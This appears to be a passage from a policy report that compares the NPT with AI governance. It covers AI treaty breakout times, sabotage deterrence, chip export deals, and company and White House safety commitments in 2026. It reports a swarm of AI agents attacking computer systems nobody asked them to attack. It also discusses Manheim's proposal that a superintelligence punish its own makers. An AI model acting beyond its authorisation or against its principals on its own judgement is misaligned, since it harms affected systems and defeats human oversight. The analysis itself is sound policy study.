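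A second war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities. Nuclear sites were among the targets, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 8 April and signed a memorandum on 18 June. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that, under the draft American officials read to reporters, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, reports that American strikes resumed on 8 July. The two governments missed the August deadline for a final agreement. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister still called the memorandum an "available basis" for talks, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows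 seriousness* (2026).

Iran therefore remains a party to the NPT, but in formal breach of its safeguards agreement. The Arms Control Association reports a further non-compliance finding in June 2026, over Iran's refusal to admit inspectors. On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto any action by the Council. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while under threat of attack, but said it would resume full safeguards when conditions permit, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

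On 23 November a foreign ministry spokesman said that Iran had made no decision to withdraw, according to Ayna.az's *Rəsmi Tehran* (2026), but the pressure to leave is growing. The head of parliament's national security committee said that members would quickly pass a withdrawal law if the leadership asked for one, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). Diao and Shadati (Xinhua, 2026) report that the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, has called for a review of Iran's membership and for building a "necessary" deterrent.

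Other governments could conclude from Iran's experience either that cheating is dangerous or that it is dangerous to stop short of building a bomb. North Korea has bombs and nobody has attacked it, while Iran had none and has been through two wars. In June, as the fighting in Iran eased, North Korea again called its nuclear status "irreversible", according to Park (2026), in *North Korea plays US-China rivalry card to justify ‘irreversible’ nuclear status*. So far, the only evidence that any government has drawn the second conclusion is statements, and no member has left the treaty because of the attacks. But the attacks have left the IAEA knowing much less about Iran's uranium than it did before the bombing.

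### How much warning AI would give

*Breakout* is a rapid move from permitted activity to the forbidden capability before others can respond. The 2015 nuclear deal was designed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for one bomb. That left others time to detect an attempt, argue about the evidence and act.

A country could cheat on an AI agreement much faster. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a file of 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A connection carrying 10¹⁰ bits a second can copy it in about 27 minutes. A country with ordinary data centres already has chips to run it.

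Training a new model takes longer, and the time depends mostly on how many chips the cheat has. The table uses the same chip speed as the earlier estimates for inspection. The last row is a rough guess.

| Route to a forbidden model | Time after the decision to cheat | What others might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Copying finished weights | Minutes to hours | A large transfer out of a data centre |
| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on a million declared chips | 3 days | Unapproved work, if monitors are watching the chips |
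| The same run on 32,000 hidden chips | 90 days | Power use and talk among staff |
| The same run, with a data centre still to build | A year or more | Construction and chip purchases |

Large declared clusters therefore need the continuous monitoring described earlier. The parties could also gain time by setting the ceiling well below the dangerous level. If the dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP, the million chips need 29 days instead of three. But every improvement in efficiency shrinks that margin, and a lower ceiling also means the parties give up more of the benefits.

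Automated research could shorten the warning further. Suppose a cheat is six months ahead of its rivals and secretly uses its AI systems to improve themselves at ten times the normal pace. It would gain another six months of progress in 18 days. If a state could use the three months' notice in Article X to prepare, that period would be far too long for an AI treaty, and the parties would need to freeze the state's largest clusters as soon as it gave notice.

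### When the gain might last

Sanctions work slowly, but they can hurt a new nuclear state for decades, because a few bombs do not free it from dependence on the rest of the world. Some AI researchers think superintelligence might free its owner from that dependence. The owner could perhaps disarm its rivals or become rich enough to ignore them, in which case no one could punish it afterwards.

The chance of being stopped in time then matters much more than the size of the penalty. Suppose a cheat gains *G* if it succeeds and loses *L* if others stop it first, and that they stop it with probability *h*. Cheating does not pay as long as

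*h* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the gain *G* and the loss *L* are both 8, a 50 per cent chance of being stopped is enough. If the gain is 100 and the loss is still 8, the chance has to be about 93 per cent. With the constant detection rate assumed in the previous section, reaching 93 per cent takes almost four times as much inspection, even if other governments act on every discovery. They might not, as the Security Council's record on Iran suggests.

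A lasting advantage is far from certain, because rivals could steal the model, catch up, or keep nuclear forces that no AI can disable. But the belief that the advantage would last is enough to tempt a government and frighten its rivals.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that if one state made a bid to dominate the others through AI, frightened rivals would sabotage its project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that capable states would probably make such threats anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn the impulse to threaten into deterrence.

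Some people who want a treaty first also support attacking data centres. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, wrote in 2023 that members of a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. It adds that both approaches assume that others can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it before anyone develops AI smarter than humans.

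Wildeford and Delaney doubt this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, and find four missing for AI and the other three uncertain. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves by small steps, and no single step obviously justifies an attack. Outsiders may not see the steps, or may be unable to tell who is behind an AI attack. An owner can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere. And a state that sabotages a nuclear power's project risks retaliation, possibly nuclear. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the first Trump administration left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

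In a reply posted under their article, one of the strategy's authors proposes drawing a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. The author argues that such a project would probably take months, and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. The reply also contends that what matters is the gap between states: if it stays small, nobody has much reason to attack, and stealing the leader's weights helps keep it small. This is a better red line than a general fear of superintelligence, but companies already automate part of their research, so governments would still have to agree on how much automation to allow.

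*The Jackpot Jinx*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a more theoretical objection. It argues that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no side can improve on by changing only its own. Whether this is right depends on what each side can see. Suppose the follower loses 3 if it sabotages the leader and 10 if it lets the leader win. If the follower can see what the leader is doing, it attacks only if the leader races, so the leader does better by holding back, and both sides can stay there. If the follower cannot see, it attacks whenever it thinks the chance of a race is above 30 per cent. It will sometimes attack a leader that is keeping its promise not to race, which gives the leader less reason to keep it.

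So sabotage cannot replace inspection or very good intelligence, because it depends on one or the other. The attacks on Iran are a closer precedent for sabotaging an AI project than the Cold War nuclear stand-off, because they too were meant to stop a programme before it produced a weapon. They wrecked the plants but left the attackers unsure where the uranium was. An attack on a data centre could likewise leave copies of the model's weights somewhere else, with no inspectors left to look for them. Israel and the United States also faced no risk of nuclear retaliation from Iran, whereas China or the United States would face that risk if it attacked the other.

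### Punishment by the AI itself

In October 2026, *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* suggested a different enforcer, the future superintelligence itself. David Manheim (2026) proposed a broad public agreement that anyone who gains by breaking an AI treaty should lose more than they gained. The superintelligence would learn of the agreement from its training data, discover that its makers had cheated, and either refuse to reward them or take away their advantage.

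Manheim argues that if a cheat builds a system that shares ordinary human values, the system will understand the treachery and act against it. Building a system without those values is even more foolish, since its makers cannot trust it either. The proposal needs no new agency or equipment, and it can reinforce whatever rules governments and companies agree on. Manheim does not think it would be enough to ensure safety.

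The dilemma leaves out the outcome a cheat would hope for, a system that reliably obeys its owner regardless of any treaty. Manheim calls this possibility self-defeating because such a system is not trustworthy. A government confident in its engineers might disagree. It could also filter the agreement out of the training data, or persuade the system that the other side had cheated first. Many people who want a treaty want it precisely so that no AI decides which governments to punish.

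The proposal could still help a little. In the example above, suppose the cheat believes there is a 50 per cent chance that its own system would turn a gain of 100 into a loss of 20. Its expected gain falls to 40, and the chance of being stopped needed to deter it falls from 93 to 83 per cent. That reduction is worth having if the proposal has no drawbacks, but people would still have to provide most of the deterrence.

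### Who signs for the companies

The governments that negotiated the NPT owned most of what they promised to control. Soviet nuclear plants all belonged to the state, and until 1964 American law did not let private companies own enriched uranium or plutonium. By contrast, private companies build frontier AI, own the weights, rent chips in several countries and know more about their models than any government does.

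Companies cannot join a treaty between states, and ordinary international law holds states only partly responsible for what companies do. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company exercises governmental authority, if the state directs or controls the conduct, or if the state adopts it as its own. Otherwise the state is responsible only for its own failures, such as neglecting to prevent harm to its neighbours. In the *Trail Smelter* case, decided in 1938 and 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that damaged land in the United States. A state must take reasonable care to prevent such harm, but it does not have to succeed.

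A treaty can require governments to regulate private companies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to criminalise the banned activities for everyone on their territory, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants. NPT safeguards cover nuclear material regardless of who owns it. Private ownership of AI is therefore no legal obstacle to a treaty, provided that each government passes laws that let it license training runs, admit inspectors and stop a company that breaks the rules.

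A treaty would also have to settle which government is responsible. An American company might train a model in a Gulf data centre and keep a copy of the weights in Europe. The state where the chips are can cut the power, while the company's home state can fine it or prosecute its managers. Making both states responsible would be safest, because otherwise a company could move its work to the more lenient one. A company might also move to a country outside the treaty, but it would need a supply of chips there.

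Making states responsible does not by itself prevent leaks. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco and took home its centrifuge designs. The designs helped Pakistan build the bomb, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Netherlands did not intend to help any of these countries. The Security Council did not require every state to outlaw such dealings by private groups until 2004, after the network's exposure.

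Khan's customers still had to build and run thousands of centrifuges, but using stolen or published model weights requires no such work. Fining the company or blaming its government afterwards would not bring the weights back. An AI treaty would therefore have to set security standards for the companies themselves and have inspectors check compliance before a dangerous model exists, whereas the NPT left the physical protection of nuclear material largely to each state.

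## Access-for-restraint deals in present AI policy

Governments already trade access to AI for promises. The United States has offered most of the access, since it can withhold the chips. In return it has mostly asked buyers to keep the chips away from China, invest in America and buy from American companies. Promises about dangerous AI have come from the companies that develop AI, and no other country has given anything in exchange for them.

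### The diffusion rule

The US Commerce Department came closest to a chip-based bargain in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies had unlimited access to advanced chips. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, could have almost none. All other countries, including India, Brazil, Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, had quotas.

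The department measured the quotas in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or 15,824. A middle-tier country could import 790 million points from 2025 to the end of 2027, which comes to

790,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

That many chips, working together at 30 per cent of full speed, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 78 days. The quota would have let a country train one very large model, but would have left no chips for its hospitals and businesses during the training.

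Governments that aligned their export controls and technology security with those of the United States could double their quota. Companies could become "verified end users" by meeting American standards for guarding data centres, screening customers and reporting on their chips. A verified company from a middle-tier country could buy the equivalent of 320,000 H100s over two years, more than six times its country's ordinary quota. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the quota.

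These conditions protected chips and model weights from theft and resale, above all to China. They did not require buyers to test their models for dangerous capabilities or limit how capable those models became. The rule therefore differed from Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country would gain access to chips by regulating frontier AI. The Commerce Department would also have checked compliance with the rule, whereas Belfield wanted an international agency to do the checking.

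The United States had not negotiated the AI Diffusion Rule with other governments, and many disliked their place in it. The rule put ten members of the European Union in the top tier and 17 in the middle one, although they share a single market. The European Commission objected. Nvidia warned that restricted buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department said that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

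The rule lasted only four months, which could make later offers of the same kind less credible. A government that had rewritten its export laws to earn a double quota would have got nothing in return. The NPT's promises of technology are vague, but no single member can cancel them by announcement, as happened with this rule.

### The Gulf agreements

In the same week, President Trump toured the Gulf and began to replace the rule with separate deals. The United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 10 megawatts to 10,000 H100s, the campus could run 5 million H100s, equal to a quarter of the world's present stock of frontier chips. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati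 company G42 and the rest to American companies building there.

In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, to align its security rules with American ones, and to stop the chips from being diverted. G42 had already removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei to win a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024.

Saudi Arabia made a similar arrangement. During a visit to Washington in November 2025, its crown prince raised the country's pledged investment in the United States from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion. The Commerce Department then authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each company's allowance exceeded the diffusion rule's basic quota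 for a whole country.

American officials check compliance through export licences, which they can refuse to renew. American companies would also operate most of the chips and could cut off a customer. These powers give the United States some of the continuing influence that nuclear suppliers got from selling fuel, although the host governments could seize the chips.

The published terms cover investment, security and limits on ties with China. They do not limit what G42 or Humain may train. Few other countries could get the same deal, because few have hundreds of billions of dollars to invest. Washington gave the Gulf states favourable terms because it wanted them as customers and partners, which is much the same reason it gave India favourable terms in 2008.

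### Export packages and Pax Silica

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, extends the offer to countries that cannot pay for a campus. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for particular countries, and the government supports the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Buyers have to respect American export controls but promise very little else, since the purpose is to get them to use American technology before they adopt Chinese technology.

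At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, American officials offered allies "sovereign AI technologies" as an alternative to international rules. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the offer and rejects global governance. Countries may well want AI that they control themselves, but the more control they have, the less the United States can take back, so it gives up the leverage that a bargain would need.

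The State Department launched Pax Silica, a more ambitious effort, on 12 December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished chips. According to the Hudson Institute, the first signatories were the United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed. India joined early in 2026 and the Philippines in April. In June the European Commission signed for the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By then the group had 24 members, and 35 countries had endorsed a joint statement on AI, according to IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026).

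The benefits to members are still modest. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) lists $50 million for a logistics platform for goods passing through Panama, a planned economic zone in Kazakhstan and a training school run with Stanford University. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* reports that the Philippines is to get a 16.2-square-kilometre zone at New Clark City, the initiative's first infrastructure project. When the group was new, an academic quoted by Fortune (2025) predicted that its growth would depend on concrete mechanisms such as finance and standards, but membership has grown much faster than those mechanisms.

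Pax Silica's members promise to cooperate on supply chains, and no agency inspects them. The Carnegie Endowment reports that some observers call the group a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints. That would make it a possible counterpart to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and it already includes several of the countries whose companies make chips or chipmaking machines. But the nuclear suppliers united around a list of items they would not sell without safeguards, while Pax Silica's members have united around competing with China. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the group, told IANS that "there's no ceiling to technology". The group could enforce a limit on AI if its governments wanted one, but so far they do not.

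### Selling chips to China

American policy on chip sales to China has changed repeatedly. After the US government tightened its controls in October 2023, Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 per cent. The H200 computes as fast as an H100 and nearly seven times as fast as an H20.

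The Commerce Department wrote the terms into a rule in January 2026. Under the rule, which excludes the newest chips, the department reviews each sale of such chips case by case instead of presuming it will refuse. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the quantity sold in the United States, and the buyer must have procedures to keep out military users and prevent unauthorised remote access.

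In this exchange, the United States receives money and a promise about who will use the chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can manage AI through the hardware it runs on. But the terms of sale don't apply that idea to safety, since a Chinese company can qualify without testing its models, reporting a large training run or keeping dangerous weights secret.

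Chinese officials regarded the chips with suspicion rather than as a favour. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "backdoors", after American legislators proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Officials later discouraged companies from buying any American chips. This suspicion complicates proposals to verify a treaty through features inside chips, because the country whose compliance matters most would be relying on hardware designed by its rival.

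Anthropic argues that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese developers back, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the controls. The company gains commercially if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips, although that does not make the argument wrong. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Washington should seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". On those terms China would get no chips in return for its restraint, only American restraint, so the United States would have to restrain itself too.

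Amodei also welcomed the steps the White House took around Xi's state visit in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't commit either government to restraint, though it might help each tell an accident from an attack.

### China's offer and the UN dialogue

China offers AI to other countries with fewer explicit conditions. Its companies release strong models that anyone can download, and its government presents this openness as help for the developing world. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with provisional headquarters in Shanghai. The action plan that China published at the same time covered infrastructure, data, open-source software, training and safety standards, but it set no limit on training runs and provided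 for no inspectors.

China has not asked for restraint in exchange for the weights, so it does not matter to Beijing that nobody can take them back. It may hope for political support, influence over technical standards and customers for its cloud companies. The offer also makes it harder for the United States to persuade other countries to accept a bargain based on access to models.

The UN is the one forum where almost every country can state its own terms. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence but does not prescribe policy. The dialogue excludes military AI and ends in a summary by its chairs, not in binding decisions. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by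 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against.

Poorer countries have asked mainly for computing power, training, finance and a say in the rules. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a fund of up to $3 billion for AI in developing countries. Divided equally among those 118, the full $3 billion would give each about $25 million, enough for some 850 H100 chips at roughly $30,000 each, but not for buildings or electricity. A company could have ordered twice as many chips without a licence under the diffusion rule.

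These requests resemble those of the non-nuclear states in the 1960s, but the countries making them have less to offer. Sweden and India could have built a bomb, and the superpowers cared whether they did. A country with no frontier developer, few chips and few AI researchers can offer little restraint today. Its cooperation could matter more if dangerous models can be trained on smaller computers, or if a treaty needs every country to admit inspectors so that nobody can hide a data centre. A government that expects either might do well to negotiate before it has the capability, because the NPT's non-nuclear members found their leverage hard to use once they had signed.

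### The slowdown commitments of September 2026

Company leaders were also making promises about dangerous AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. Amodei had changed his mind because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and because a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

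Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same ongoing access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, with government help where competition law forbids such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

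Within nine hours, the heads of the main competitors had agreed, at least in general. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said that the details needed working through (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

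The only specific commitment among these was access for evaluators. Nobody named a speed, a date or a level of capability. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who opposed the idea, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Failing to do so, he wrote, would show that they wanted rules that favoured themselves. The challenge was unfriendly but reasonable, because without a definition of "slow" it is hard to tell whether a company has kept a promise to slow down.

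Other critics asked who had given these companies the right to decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few powerful laboratories in one country agreeing on limits for everyone. Gomez competes with those laboratories, but France and India made much the same complaint about the nuclear powers. The complaint would be stronger against a group of companies that no voters chose.

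Amodei conceded that a slowdown in democratic countries cannot exceed their lead over China. The limit is tighter than it sounds. Suppose the lead is *L* months and the leaders slow to a fraction *s* of their former pace while their rivals carry on as before. The rivals catch up after

*L* / (1 − *s*) months

If the leading companies are six months ahead, slowing to three-quarters speed uses up their lead in two years, and slowing to half speed uses it up in one. Either way, the slowdown has delayed them by six months when their rivals catch up. Amodei hopes pacing can gain "an extra year or two". On these figures, the companies cannot gain that much time without falling behind unless China also slows down or loses access to chips.

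### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI (called SpaceX in later documents) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that the accord's title uses the term Trump had ordered federal agencies to adopt that day in place of "artificial intelligence".

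The Accord calls for four layers of control, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). A company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

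The companies set dates for these steps on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the timetable:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for building technical controls |
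| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards that its controls must meet |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene its independent directors to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They also check only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company that intends its controls to be weak could pass. Much therefore depends on the minimum standards due in January, and the Accord leaves the companies to work out shared standards at regular meetings.

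Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may "make sense to codify these steps" later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, found that the signatories already disagreed about what they had done, with Amodei calling the Accord only "a start" and Sacks presenting it as the companies accepting responsibility.

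In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Accord includes no such government check between developer and customer. Like the Accord, these reviews depend on the companies' consent. They also take place after training, when someone could already have stolen the model.

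### Why promises by companies are not a bargain between states

A president signed the Accord, but all its duties fall on the companies. The United States does not promise other countries that American developers will comply. If OpenAI dismissed its auditor, China could not claim a breach, because it was never a party to the Accord. Under the law of state responsibility, the United States would be responsible only for its own failure to prevent harm.

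Other countries also have no way to check whether the companies comply. The IAEA reports on its inspections to a board of 35 governments, while an auditor under the Accord reports to the directors of the company that hired it. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that, until companies settle and publish the measures, such audits would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

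Above all, no state has accepted a limit because American companies accepted one, and countries that stay behind receive no chips, models or income from the companies' promises. Berkowitz found no sign of a similar movement in China. Each company can also withdraw from its promises at any time.

The promises could still become part of a bargain. Euratom's members inspected one another before the NPT existed, and the IAEA later agreed to verify their system without replacing it. If Congress turned the Accord's standards into law, an international agency could check American regulators' work in the same way, and China might accept equivalent duties for its own companies. In November Amodei outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of frontier development. With such a law, the United States could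 make a commitment to another government and show that it was keeping it.

### Which parts of the NPT each arrangement has

| Arrangement | What one side offers | What the other promises | Who checks | What it shares with the NPT | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule (withdrawn) | Chips, up to a quota | Protection against theft and resale | US Commerce Department | Conditions on exports, unequal classes of states | Consent of the buyers, limits on dangerous AI |
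| Gulf agreements | Chips and data centres | Investment, security and distance from China | US licensing officials and cloud companies | Technology on conditions | Limits on dangerous AI, international inspectors |
| AI Exports Program | Complete packages and finance | Respect for export controls | US government | Help with peaceful uses | Any renunciation |
| Pax Silica | Projects and a place in the supply chain | Cooperation on supply chains | No inspectors | Benefits for members | Any renunciation or inspection |
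| Chip sales to China | Chips below the best | A share of revenue and no military users | US laboratory and licensing officials | Conditions on exports | Limits on dangerous AI, a stable offer |
| China's proposals | Open models and training | Nothing specific | No inspectors | Help with peaceful uses | Any renunciation or inspection |
| UN dialogue | A hearing for all members | Nothing binding | A panel that assesses evidence | Nearly universal membership, regular meetings | Benefits, limits and inspection |
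| September commitments | Slower development and access for evaluators | Nothing | Evaluators invited by the companies | Restraint by the leaders, without a date | Any duty on states, anything in return |
| White House Accord | Controls and audits | Nothing | Auditors hired by the companies | Regular checks, with some deadlines | Any duty on states, foreign access to the results |

The arrangements that supply technology copy Article IV and the export rule in Article III, but they lack an equivalent of Article II, under which the receiver gives up the dangerous capability. The companies' promises come closest to Article VI, because the leading companies say they will hold back but, as in Article VI, don't specify how much or for how long. The US government has kept these two kinds of arrangement separate. An official who licenses chips for Abu Dhabi does not ask what G42 will train on them,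 and a company that hires an auditor under the Accord gets no restraint in return from its rivals in Hangzhou or Beijing.
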